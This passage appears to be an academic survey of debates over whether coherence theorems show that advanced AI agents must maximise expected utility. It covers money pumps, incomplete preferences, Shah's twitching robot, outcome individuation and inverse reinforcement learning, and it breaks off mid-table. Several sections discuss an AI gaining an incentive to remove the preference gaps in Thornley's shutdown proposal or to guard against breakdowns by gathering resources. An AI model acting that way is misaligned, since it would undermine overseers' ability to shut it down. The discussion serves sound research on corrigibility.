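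Yudkowsky thinks advanced agents may still make such slips, but he expects that humans won't be able to predict any large ones, because the agent can also work out whatever we can work out easily. An incoherence that never causes the agent a loss might persist, but then nobody could exploit it.

This claim concerns how highly optimised agents appear, and Yudkowsky distinguishes these agents from merely intelligent ones. Engineers might build a very capable system by running a fixed set of algorithms on an enormous amount of computing power, while preventing it from rewriting itself or building successors, and such a system could stay predictably incoherent. Elsewhere on Arbital, he put a 75% probability on strong, general optimisation having shaped any agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival, which leaves a 25% chance that the second premise doesn't apply to the agents we most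 need to understand. Arbital also warns that a safe method of building AI should not depend on the system becoming coherent unless there are other safeguards.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, has described three ways strong optimisation could leave an agent incoherent. The first is that training covers only some of the situations an agent will meet. A machine trained on apples, oranges and plums has had no chance to lose money on melons, so its choices about melons may be inconsistent. Dai adds that very broad training might instead produce an agent that explicitly maximises expected utility even in unfamiliar situations, but that it could be hard to predict what it would maximise there.

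An agent might also remain incoherent to save computation. The researcher Eric Drexler has suggested keeping AI systems safe by optimising them to use few computing resources, and tolerating some incoherence can take less computation than removing it. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and a developer who stopped penalising its use would probably end up with a more competitive system.

Finally, the designers may want an incoherent agent. Eckersley, for example, suggested that an AI could deal with moral uncertainty by giving each decision to a randomly chosen subagent representing one moral theory. But the subagents might merge, or one might use its turn to take over the whole system. Of the three, incomplete training seems the hardest to avoid, since nobody can test a general-purpose system in every situation it might face.

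### Thornley's objection

Wei Dai's cases all concern the second premise, while Thornley objects to the first. He argues that writers on AI safety have for well over a decade cited theorems as proof that an agent must either be representable as an expected utility maximiser or be liable to follow dominated strategies, and that none of these theorems shows this.

| Result | Content | Why it falls short |
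| --- | --- | --- |
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit an expected utility formula | Doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be led into bets that guarantee a loss | Constrains beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Doesn't mention preferences or losses |
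| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, none of them zero | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The last row matters most because Yudkowsky relied on the complete class theorem, which does refer to dominated strategies. But the theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who also came up with the taxi argument. In Thornley's reading, Omohundro overlooked completeness and so treated the absence of cycles as if it guaranteed a ranking of all the options.

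Money-pump arguments don't show that agents without a utility function are bound to lose, because they rely on assumptions about how the agent will behave, and Thornley thinks one of those assumptions is false. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity also all assume completeness. If an agent can safely have preferential gaps, and so violate completeness, those pumps don't show that it has to satisfy those three axioms either.

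Some readers objected that Thornley was only attacking the phrase "coherence theorems." Arbital's *Coherence theorems* uses the term loosely, both for results roughly of the form that an agent that doesn't seem to have a consistent preference ordering must be following dominated strategies, and for results that connect coherent beliefs or decisions to some mathematical structure. One critic compared Thornley's title to announcing that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions don't always hold.

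Another critic supplied a small theorem of the missing kind. Suppose an agent has a fixed price it will pay to move from any situation to any other, and the price is negative if the agent would have to be paid to move. If no round trip leaves the agent with a net loss of money, its preferences can't run in a circle. For example, an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose and another $50 to go on to Berkeley must demand at least $100 to return to San Francisco, or a driver could profit by taking it around the loop.

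Thornley accepts the theorem but replies that it rules out only cycles. It also tacitly assumes completeness, because an agent with a price for every move has no gaps in its preferences. He doesn't mind how people use the term "coherence theorem", as long as they don't claim that such a theorem shows every agent to be an expected utility maximiser. The argument about the name doesn't seem to matter much, because Thornley and this critic agree on the mathematics and agree that completeness needs a separate defence.

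### The painting, the violin and the missing dollar

The usual defence of the claim that agents without a utility function are bound to lose is a money-pump argument for completeness. Suppose an agent owns a painting and a dollar. It prefers the painting with the dollar to the painting alone, but it has a preferential gap between a violin and either of these.

A dealer offers the violin in exchange for the painting and the dollar. The agent doesn't prefer what it already has to the violin, so it might accept. The dealer then offers the painting, without the dollar, in exchange for the violin. Again the agent has no preference, so it might accept. If it makes both trades, it has its painting back but has lost a dollar. That is a dominated strategy, since it could have kept the dollar by refusing both offers.

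But unlike in the taxi rides, the agent's preferences didn't force it to accept. Thornley proposes that an agent should never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. When the agent took the violin, it turned down the painting with the dollar. The painting alone is worse than that, so under this rule the agent keeps the violin. It gives up nothing by refusing, since it never preferred the painting alone to the violin.

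The rule could make the agent act against a preference only if the agent turned down some option X and then had to choose between something worse than X and something worse still. Both options would then be worse than X, so an agent that saw this coming would have taken X. Thornley's proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows what trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards from the last one. He says that if the agent lacks the knowledge or the reasoning ability, we can blame its losses on that and not on its preferences.

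Commenters found a problem with the rule when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the agent gives up the painting and the dollar for a closed crate that probably contains a violin, and the crate turns out to be empty. If the dealer then offers the bare painting for the empty crate, the agent should accept, but the rule forbids it. Thornley's revised rule applies only if the agent has learned nothing new about the uncertain outcome since it turned down the earlier option.

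Sceptics argue that a powerful machine would not have preferential gaps, because a clever agent unsure whether it wants the painting or the violin would think harder until it had a view. That is plausible when the stakes are high, but ranking everything could take a great deal of computation. A machine might also learn gaps from the humans it imitates, or its designers might put them there on purpose, as in Thornley's shutdown proposal, which depends on an agent that has no preference between being shut down early and running for longer.

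### The incentive to close the gaps

Wentworth and Lorell (2023) mainly reply, in *Why Not Subagents?*, that an agent can be safe from dealers and still miss opportunities. Wentworth had previously argued that an agent with incomplete preferences could be like a committee whose members can each veto a trade, and that nobody could exploit such a committee. He changed his mind after Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, persuaded him that the members would do better by making a deal with each other.

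In their example, John and David have to share a pizza, and they value the toppings as follows.

| | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Someone occasionally offers John and David a different pizza in place of their current one, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. No utility function for the pair can represent these preferences. If "no preference" meant equal utility, mushroom would have the same utility as anchovy, and anchovy the same as pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utility, which contradicts the pair's preference for pepperoni.

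Now suppose each man gives up one veto. David gains 2 and John loses 1 in going from mushroom to anchovy, while David loses 1 and John gains 2 in going from anchovy to pepperoni. If both changes happen, each man is better off by 1. The pair also now has a complete ranking, which from best to worst is sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

The deal doesn't always work in this simple form. If there are three chances to go from anchovy to pepperoni for every chance to go from mushroom to anchovy, David gains 2 and loses 3, so he won't sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. David could agree to give up his veto with probability one third, decided when they sign. Ignoring knock-on effects, the two changes then happen equally often on average, and both men expect to gain 1 again.

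They argue that the same trick works whenever an agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and some third option. The painting and the violin fit this description. They claim that such an agent has an incentive to commit to a fuller ranking or to modify itself, and that this incentive disappears only when a utility function fits its preferences. If this is right, it is a problem for Thornley's shutdown proposal, because the machine would have a reason to remove the gaps in its preferences that are supposed to keep it safe.

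Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and list several weaknesses. John and David might disagree about which offers are likely to come, in which case no probability may suit both. It is also odd for them to plan ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future whenever they trade. Wentworth and Lorell reply that this can happen if the planning comes from elsewhere, such as from a designer or a training process.

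A more basic objection is that an agent with preferential gaps needn't consist of subagents that can each veto a trade. Suppose an agent has a preferential gap between a painting and a violin, and it owns the painting. A dealer will swap the painting for the violin, then swap the violin for the painting plus a dollar. An agent that trades only when it prefers the new item refuses the first swap and misses a free dollar. A contract between subagents would fix that, but a single agent could also fix it by considering both swaps together before deciding.

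### Choosing between whole plans

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turns this idea into a formal rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. Put simply, the agent considers all available plans, rejects any that leads to a worse outcome than another would, and picks freely among the rest. While carrying out its chosen plan, it never switches to one it rejected at the start.

In both of the dealer's games, the agent can end up with the violin, the painting alone, or the painting and a dollar. The painting alone is worse than the painting and a dollar, so the agent rejects every plan that ends with the painting alone. It finishes with one of the other two outcomes, and so neither loses a dollar nor passes one up.

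Petersen proves that agents using this rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. The proof covers uncertain outcomes, including cases in which the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The preferences need not be complete or even transitive, as long as they contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. The traveller's preferences fail this condition, so the result doesn't apply to her. Together with the theorem about round trips, this suggests that money pumps are a good argument against cyclic preferences but a poor one against incomplete ones.

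In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales also rejects the argument from exploitation. He argues that an advanced AI can avoid exploitation without acting as if it maximised expected utility, but he thinks the way the argument fails can teach us something about how to model such systems.

An agent following a rule like this might still gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete, because each choice limits the later ones. Petersen calls this trammelling. In a part of the article written with Eric Chen, he responds with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't mean it preferred the hay all along, since either choice was acceptable at the start.

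The answer is harder when the agent meets options it had never thought of. Suppose it swaps the painting and the dollar for the violin, expecting no further offers, and a dealer then offers it the bare painting. To avoid a loss, it has to refuse, so in practice one of the gaps in its preferences has closed. Petersen proves that this process has a limit. Suppose the options are a painting with up to $9 and a violin with up to $9, and the agent can never compare a painting with a violin. However many surprises it meets, it will still be free to choose either the painting with $9 or the violin with $9.

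A critic objected in a comment on the article that this freedom is the wrong thing to protect. In the shutdown problem, the designers don't want an agent that arbitrarily picks at the start whether the button gets pressed and then works to bring about that outcome. They care about how the agent behaves after it picks, and from then on it would act much like an agent with complete preferences. The objection has some force, but it assumes that the agent's plans include control over the button. Whether a particular set of gaps in the agent's preferences would prevent that depends on which options the gaps are between, and Petersen says such worries have to be settled case by case.

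The critic's point also supports Yudkowsky's conclusion, which was only that advanced agents will look coherent. Suppose an observer sees an agent swap the painting and the dollar for the violin, then refuse to swap the violin for the painting alone. She can explain both choices by giving the violin a utility of 3, the painting with the dollar 2, and the painting alone 1. But a second copy of the agent, with the same preferences, may keep the painting and the dollar, and a third copy that starts with a violin may swap it for the painting alone. Her utilities would mislead her about both. To find the gap in the agents' preferences, she would have to test many copies, adding a dollar to one side and then to the other. She would also have to assume that the agents care about paintings, violins and dollars rather than, say, the order in which they receive them.

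## Whether observed behaviour can ever be incoherent

The observer looking for the gap between the painting and the violin had to assume that the agents cared about paintings, violins and dollars. If she instead allows that an agent could care about anything, including the order in which things happen, she can never show that its behaviour is incoherent, because whatever it does, she can find a utility function that it maximises.

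Rohin Shah built his 2018 reply to Yudkowsky on this fact. His *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* describes three agents that maximise the expected value of some utility function, though nobody would credit them with goals: a robot that twitches all the time, an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with the letter A, and one that follows a randomly generated policy.

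### A utility function for a twitching robot

Suppose a robot can twitch left (L) or right (R), and a random number generator controls its motors. Over three steps, it has eight possible histories, from LLL to RRR. If the robot goes left, then right, then right again, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to LRR and 0 to the other seven histories.

The robot chose perfectly by this standard. Going left at the first step kept LRR within reach, while going right would have left it with at most 0, and its later twitches were optimal for the same reason. If the generator had produced RLR, we would have assigned the 1 to RLR instead. Each of the eight histories has a utility function of this kind, so nothing the robot could do would count against the claim that it maximises utility.

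This covers only what the robot did, but its policy also specifies what it would have done after, say, going right at the start. The robot might have to choose at seven points (one at the first step, two at the second and four at the third), so there are 2⁷ = 128 policies, and 16 of them lead to LRR. Our utility function doesn't distinguish between those 16, because once the robot leaves the path to LRR, every history it can still reach scores 0.

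Shah's own version solves this by giving the robot a point for each action that matches what its policy prescribes after the history so far. From any step onwards, the robot gets the maximum score by following its policy and loses a point each time it departs from it. So even someone who knows the robot's whole policy can't use it to show that the robot isn't a maximiser.

The points can reward an agent for departing from its policy if it influences how long it runs. A robot whose policy is to run down its battery after three steps might lose one point by plugging itself in and then collect ten more. We can prevent this by awarding no points after the first departure, but then we again can't use the utility function to predict what the robot would do after departing.

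### What follows from the construction

If every policy maximises some utility function, we learn nothing about a machine's policy from the fact that it maximises one, and we can't infer that the machine has goals. An argument that a machine will seize resources because it maximises expected utility therefore needs another premise. Without one, the argument would also apply to the twitching robot.

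A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible might be dangerous, because it would have a reason to guard against breakdowns and might gather resources to do so. Shah answers that the twitching robot, a random number generator attached to some motors, isn't trying to twitch. If it breaks down at the second step, its behaviour still maximizes a utility function, because we can assign a utility of 1 to the history in which it breaks down then.

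Shah makes a similar point about the fear that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. Suppose we meant to assign 0 to every history in which he needlessly stubs his toe, but accidentally assigned 1 to one of them. The utility function would be slightly wrong, but the worst result would be a sore toe. The frightening examples involve mistakes about something much more general, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. Only a small, special group of utility functions can go wrong in that way.

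Advanced AI could still have goals. Shah agrees that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot, but he regards this as an empirical fact about the people who build machines, which no coherence theorem could establish. He also expects a machine that explicitly stores a utility function and calculates with it to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function has to be fairly simple.

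This doesn't show that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is empty. Most of their axioms concern lotteries, and we described the robot's world without any. That leaves only the requirement that the robot rank histories consistently, and we can't observe a violation of that when it produces just one history out of eight. If we could offer it choices between lotteries over its histories, some patterns of choices would violate the axioms. Shah has agreed that expected utility maximisation has content for someone who knows a system's counterfactual behaviour.

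Shah thinks of the theorem as a way of describing choices compactly. Eight outcomes make 28 pairs, but anyone with consistent preferences can replace the 28 comparisons with a ranking of eight items. If the preferences also satisfy the other axioms, eight numbers are enough to describe preferences over all the lotteries too, much as three were for the melon, the pear and the lemon. But the twitching robot's utility function is no shorter than a recording of its twitches, and we needed the recording to write the function.

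### From hypothetical choices to observed behaviour

Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* concludes that Shah is broadly right but makes the issue look simpler than it is. Ngo starts from a mismatch between von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Yudkowsky's claim that highly optimised agents will appear coherent.

The theorem is about an agent's preferences at a single moment. Its outcomes exclude one another, so once one happens, the agent's preferences about the rest may change. Someone who has just won $1 million will probably care less about the next prize. These preferences are largely hypothetical, because nobody can watch an agent choose a lottery, receive the outcome, and then go back to the same moment to choose again. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows the probabilities. Yudkowsky's claim, however, is about what we would see an agent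 do over time with imperfect information, so it first needs a definition of coherence for that situation.

Ngo treats the world as a Markov decision process without rewards and considers two definitions, one in which the agent has preferences over trajectories and one in which it has preferences over states.

If outcomes are trajectories, the traveller who pays $50 three times to end up back in San Francisco may prefer trajectories in which she goes round in a circle. The definition still has content, because her answers might conflict if we could ask her about every pair of lotteries over trajectories. But if we can only watch her for a limited number of steps, we see part of one trajectory, and some coherent set of preferences always ranks what she did above everything else she could have done. Ngo considers this a decisive objection to any claim that agents will "appear coherent" in this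 sense. Since Yudkowsky uses the traveller as an example of incoherence, Ngo infers that he doesn't have trajectories in mind.

If outcomes are states of the world, her behaviour is incoherent, because she spent $150 to end up in San Francisco when she could have stayed there and kept the money. But this definition also rules out goals that seem reasonable. Suppose a writer wants her book to have at least one reader in every year of the coming millennium. In any given year, the records of whether anyone read it the year before may be missing or forged, so no snapshot of the world contains enough information to tell whether she has succeeded. Shah suggested to Ngo the similar case of a musician who wants to play a great song in full. He wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had already played the rest.

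Ngo thinks such goals are common. Almost everybody cares to some extent about acting honourably or following moral rules, and so cares about how things come about as well as how they end up. Some proposals for safe AI also involve such goals. Drexler wants to build AI out of services that use a limited amount of time and resources, and these limits can't be expressed as a preference over single states.

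One could object that the laws of nature seem to be reversible, so the complete present state of the universe contains its whole history, including who read the book. Ngo replies that our expectations about AI shouldn't depend on such low-level features of physics. And if the objection worked, preferences over states could encode any preference over trajectories, so the definition would be just as empty.

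No coherence theorem determines whether an agent's preferences have to be over states or trajectories. People who expect advanced AI to have coherent preferences over states therefore need another argument, and in 2019 Ngo wasn't aware of a compelling one.

### How the traveller can still escape

Suppose we restrict the traveller to preferences over states anyway. Ngo thinks that we still can't convict her.

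An agent may be indifferent between all states, including those in which it has more money, and then nothing it does is a mistake. Economists close the same loophole in Afriat's test by assuming that buyers prefer more of a good to less. We could exclude agents that are indifferent too often, but Ngo points out that "too often" is a matter of opinion. A rule against ties would exclude almost no reward functions drawn at random from a continuous distribution, because the chance of an exact tie for the best trajectory would be zero. But real preferences aren't random draws, and a machine that cares only about fruit, for example, is indifferent to the colour of the stall that sells it.

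Her beliefs may also be odd. When information is imperfect, we can only ask whether an agent does what is best according to its beliefs, and we have to guess the beliefs from the same behaviour. The best definition Ngo can find counts an agent as coherent if there is some set of starting beliefs, and some coherent preferences, that make all its choices optimal as long as it updates its beliefs correctly. Suppose the traveller is sure that each time she arrives anywhere there is a 50% chance that somebody will hand her $1,000. Then each ride is worth

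0.5 × $1,000 − $50 = $450

to her. She arrives three times and gets nothing. She thinks that had a one in eight chance of happening, and since she considers each arrival independent of the others, she has no reason to change her mind and buys another ticket. We might insist on reasonable starting beliefs, but there is no agreement about what makes them reasonable.

An observer who is wrong about an agent's beliefs can misread even a simple choice. In *Objects of revealed preference*, Schwarz imagines someone with a cup of water and a cup of petrol in front of him who doesn't know which is which. If he takes the petrol, we would be wrong to conclude that he prefers it to water.

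Finally, the traveller never returns to exactly the state she left. She is slightly older, the sun has moved, and she remembers the trip. "San Francisco before the journey" and "San Francisco after the journey" are therefore different states, so her preferences aren't circular. Ngo thinks we shouldn't ignore her memories, because they can be very valuable. An agent may benefit from leaving a good place, exploring a bad one and coming back, because it learns something on the way.

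We usually ignore small differences between options when we judge whether people's preferences are consistent. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, I will suspect that your preferences are inconsistent, although strictly speaking the second offer was for an ice cream plus the memory of having refused one. We also assume that nobody cares about the precise pattern of static on a television or the exact timing of rustling leaves, but the coherence axioms allow an agent to care about these things enormously.

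### Ngo's conclusion, and why he rewrote the argument

Ngo thinks Yudkowsky's claim would need several qualifications to be both true and informative. The agent would have to appear coherent about outcomes sorted by the features humans consider important, leaving aside goals that extend over time, and it would need a reasonable prior and not too much indifference. Ngo thinks these qualifications are too vague for the coherence theorems, which are mathematical, to support the qualified claim. He would rather stop using formal coherence to predict what real systems do and talk about goal-directedness instead, a concept that is openly subjective but doesn't exclude any of the goals people have.

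I think Ngo is right that the claim needs these qualifications but a little too quick to dismiss the theorems.

The theorems hold for any fixed list of outcomes, regardless of who chose it. Economists chose a list of goods, and Afriat's test then showed incoherence in the buyer who bought a lot of whichever fruit was expensive. But the theorems can't be used to choose the list, or to show that an AI will care about the outcomes on it.

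Ngo substantially rewrote the post soon after publishing it because he noticed problems with the framing, which he said had made the post less coherent. The first version defined coherence directly in terms of observed choices. It also required utilities over states to satisfy the Bellman equations, which set the value of a state equal to its own worth plus the expected value of the best course of action from there. The rewritten version separates what an agent's preferences are about from how much of them we can observe, and adds the arguments about indifference and odd beliefs.

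It also drops an argument that an agent's utility function might change over time. Ngo had mostly answered this argument himself by noting that a very capable agent would have good reason to keep its utility function fixed. His overall conclusion stayed the same.

### How finely to divide outcomes

Philosophers had argued about this problem for decades. After writing his post, Shah read James Dreier's *Rational preference* (1996) and found that it contained basically all of the post's technical content. Dreier had pointed out that people cannot reveal intransitive preferences through behaviour, because the option they turn down on one occasion is never quite the same as the one they accept on another.

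The standard example comes from John Broome's 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to going mountaineering, but he prefers mountaineering to staying at home. He has an explanation. Sightseeing bores him and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. (Choosing Rome over the mountains strikes him as cultured, so cowardice doesn't come into it.) If we treat staying at home as two different outcomes, his ranking from best to worst becomes

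home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, home as a coward,

and the circle disappears.

That seems a fair description of Maurice. But *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) applies the same treatment to Herb, an investor who only wants a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but he prefers Volkswagen to Fiat because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. If we divide his outcomes into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", his preferences are no longer circular either. This works for any three options, so if we may divide outcomes as finely as we like, no preferences can violate transitivity.

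Suppose you take an apple rather than a banana. Schwarz points out that you might want to leave the banana for him, prefer whatever is on the left, or like apples on Monday afternoons in Paris. If we describe the options finely enough to allow for all of these, the same option never appears in two different choices, and we can't work out your utilities by comparing choices. Economists avoid the problem by assuming that people care only about bundles of goods. Schwarz objects that this often misrepresents what people value, but he knows of no good solution.

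Redescribing outcomes can make choices satisfy an axiom only because the axiom no longer applies to them. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss Sen's example of a polite guest who takes the middle piece of cake when there are three, but the smaller of the remaining two when the largest is missing. This violates condition α, as the choices of the guest with the apples did. We could describe each piece together with what it leaves for the other guest, but then the two menus have no items in common, so α doesn't apply. It seems better to describe the pieces by rank. She takes the second-largest both times, so we can predict that she would take the second-largest of four.

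Baccelli and Mongin also tested the redescription of Allais's problem, in which winning nothing feels worse after you have turned down a sure gain. When they worked it out in detail using existing theories of regret and disappointment, it could preserve the independence axiom or reproduce the choices that Allais defended, but not both.

### Does rationality limit which differences count?

Broome counts two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. If staying at home really would be cowardly, it is worse than staying at home when the alternative was Rome, so Maurice may treat the two as different outcomes. Herb presumably cannot distinguish his shares in this way, because a Fiat share pays the same return whatever else was for sale.

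This conflicts with a popular view of rationality. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) describes a Humean as someone who believes that no preference is irrational on its own, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of your little finger. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as circular ones. Broome argues that she can't consistently add this. To stop Herb from dividing his outcomes, she has to call it irrational for him to prefer "Fiat next to Renault" to "Fiat next to Volkswagen", which is a single preference.

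Utility functions attract people who think about AI as a definition of agency partly because they seem to fit a machine with any goals, however strange, as long as its preferences are consistent. This is a moderate Humean's view of the machine. But if Broome is right, we can't say whether its preferences are consistent until we have decided which differences it may reasonably care about, and it is hard to see how we would decide that for a mind very unlike ours.

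Broome's principle is also hard to apply to Maurice. Filipović, developing a worry of José Luis Bermúdez's, supposes that Maurice would spend his day at home watching a documentary about mountains and would feel silly for having refused the real ones. To decide whether feeling silly makes this a different outcome, we must already know whether it's rational for Maurice to mind, which the principle was supposed to settle. If his feeling silly does count, we also need a reason why Herb's hatred doesn't.

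Dreier wanted a test of consistency that leaves people free to care about whatever they like. Maurice can never choose between mountaineering and "staying at home when the alternative is Rome", because in that choice the alternative to home would be mountaineering. But he can imagine staying home without it being cowardly, and ask himself whether he would like that more than mountaineering. He ranks home without cowardice above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to rank home without cowardice above mountaineering. If he doesn't, his preferences are inconsistent after all.

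Dreier's test gives transitivity some content, but it doesn't help anyone who only observes behaviour, because no choice could reveal the preferences the test depends on. Filipović adds that Herb would pass the test anyway, since he could easily have imaginary preferences that match his real ones.

Another reply is that decision theory isn't meant to tell us how to describe the options. Filipović attributes this view to Mamou, who thinks the theory applies only once someone has described the options in a way that includes everything the agent cares about. Most decision theorists probably agree, and this fits Grace's view that coherence depends on the preferences an actor really has. But Herb would say that he cares very much about what else is on offer. Mamou's view also means that we need to know what a machine cares about before we can test whether it is coherent.

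Filipović would rather divide outcomes less finely and accept that requirements such as transitivity hold in some domains but not others. Transitivity might then apply to Herb's investments but not to Maurice's holidays. This seems sensible, though it gives up on a single formal test for every agent.

### Telling goals from mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms assume that a system has goals and try to infer them from its behaviour. They start with a policy and look for a reward function that would explain it, which reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward function is given and the algorithm looks for a good policy.

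In one of the first papers on the method, published in 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell recognised that behaviour doesn't determine a unique reward. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits anything an agent might do, because it makes every policy optimal. They therefore looked for the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since the zero and the unit of a reward function are as arbitrary as those of a utility function. We can remove more of it by observing the agent in many different environments, if it always acts optimally. But real agents make mistakes, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a resulting ambiguity that can remain however much we observe them.

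An agent can be modelled as a reward function and a planner, which turns the rewards into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and blunders. Even an observer who knows the agent's entire policy and everything about its environment can't work out the reward function, because for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs the policy.

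Take Robert, the hospital administrator who spends his budget to save as many lives as he can. All of these fit his behaviour perfectly:

| Robert's planner | Robert's reward |
| --- | --- |
| Fairly sensible, with some human biases | Positive for saving lives |
| Ignores rewards and outputs Robert's policy | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Robert does, 0 for anything else |
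| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Robert does, 0 for anything else |
| The sensible planner in reverse, working against its rewards | Negative for saving lives |

Giving Robert a reward of 1 for whatever he does repeats Shah's construction. In the last row, Robert wants his patients to die but is extremely bad at causing their deaths.

The sensible explanation is not necessarily the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. Any planner and reward that fit Robert also generate his policy, with only a little extra code to run the planner on the reward. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The explanations in the middle three rows are his policy plus a few lines of code, so they are very close to that minimum.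 The murderous Robert needs only two more minus signs than the benevolent one, so simplicity can hardly separate a goal from its opposite.

The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify Robert's biases in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a human planner would have to include the size of every such effect. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, and they argue for this but don't prove it. Their measure also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest. They reply that in any reasonable language the extra steps take very little code.

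An AI that tries to serve people by working out what they want could therefore serve them badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about corrupted reward signals, by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy the AI follows, some reward function fits everything it has seen and makes that policy fall short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

In practice, researchers make an assumption about the planner, commonly that people choose better options more often, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of each option's value. Someone who values an orange at 2 and an apple at 1 would then take the orange about 73% of the time. This assumption allows for random slips but not for systematic mistakes. If a driver takes the same wrong exit every evening, an algorithm based on this assumption will infer that she likes the detour.

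Yet people constantly make judgments about one another's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. But when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky presented people with Allais's choices in 1974, the participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. So whether someone who prefers the sure $2,400 has made a mistake or just cares about certainty depends partly on who is judging.

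All of this assumes that the observer can see only behaviour. An engineer can sometimes learn more by opening the machine. In the fruit machine with stored numbers, she could find the values in one place and the procedure that uses them in another, while in the one with the long table of answers she would find only the table.

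## How defenders give coherence content again

Nobody in this debate disputes Shah's point that, whatever the twitching robot does, we can construct a utility function over complete histories that gives its history the top score. Defenders of the coherence argument don't think this settles much. John Wentworth has called the claim that all behaviour maximises expected utility wildly misleading, and Shah has agreed that it misleads people who hear it on its own.

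Defenders restrict what may count as an outcome, or add facts about how people build machines and how minds work. The resulting definition should exclude some systems, make it possible to predict new behaviour, apply to machines with limited knowledge and computing power, and show a designer what to change.

### Differences that nobody selects for

Yudkowsky's argument relies on an optimiser that finds and removes waste. Wei Dai, replying to Ngo, suggested using such optimisers to define outcomes. Under his proposal, two trajectories count as the same outcome if no optimisation process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them, and the utility function assigns numbers only to outcomes. No company, species or training run is likely to distinguish between a robot twitching left-right-right and one twitching right-left-right, so these histories get the same utility, and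 we can no longer give 1 to the first and 0 to everything else.

This removes less than it seems to. We can still give a utility of 1 to every history in which the robot twitches, whatever the pattern, and its behaviour again gets the top score. But this utility function describes a robot that wants to twitch, and such a robot would guard against breakdowns. We can check whether ours does, so the description can now turn out to be wrong, provided we choose it in advance. The traveller who rides in circles still can't be called incoherent, because many people pay for round trips and many businesses care whether they do.

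Ngo answered with Shah's point that what people would build is an empirical question, and said he didn't think coherence arguments help much in answering it. Dai replied that Yudkowsky's claim at least had a reasonable reading to which Shah's objection didn't apply, though he wasn't sure what larger conclusion Yudkowsky wanted to draw from it.

Shah read Yudkowsky as claiming that every intelligent machine must be an expected utility maximiser. If that were true, designers could influence such a machine only through its utility function, and they could discard any alignment proposal that works in some other way. Dai objected that Yudkowsky's claim was about highly optimised agents, not intelligent ones. Shah became less sure of his reading, but said he didn't know what "optimised" meant, since Dijkstra's algorithm for finding shortest paths is known and fixed and already seems highly optimised.

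Dai's groups are most useful when we know which optimisers are involved. The designers of a fruit machine can list what its training process scores and what its customers notice. Such a list is harder to write for a future AI, because the AI may itself be an optimiser that responds to differences nobody else cares about.

### A theorem about whole policies

Wentworth and Lorell restrict outcomes in a different way, in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). They use a Markov decision process without chance, in which the present state and action fix the next state. The agent knows the state and the time but has no other memory. Only the state at a final time T has value, and nothing that happens earlier earns any reward. The value of an earlier state is then the value of the best state the agent can still reach from it:

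V(S, t) = the largest V(S′, t + 1) among the states S′ that the agent can reach from S in one step.

A policy is optimal if it always moves to a reachable state with the highest value. If all final states are equally valuable, every policy is optimal, so Wentworth and Lorell call this case trivial. They prove that some policies are optimal only in the trivial case.

Suppose the fruit machine reaches the last round with either a melon or a pear and must swap it for an apple or an orange, so it has four possible policies.

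| With a melon, it takes | With a pear, it takes | The policy is optimal if |
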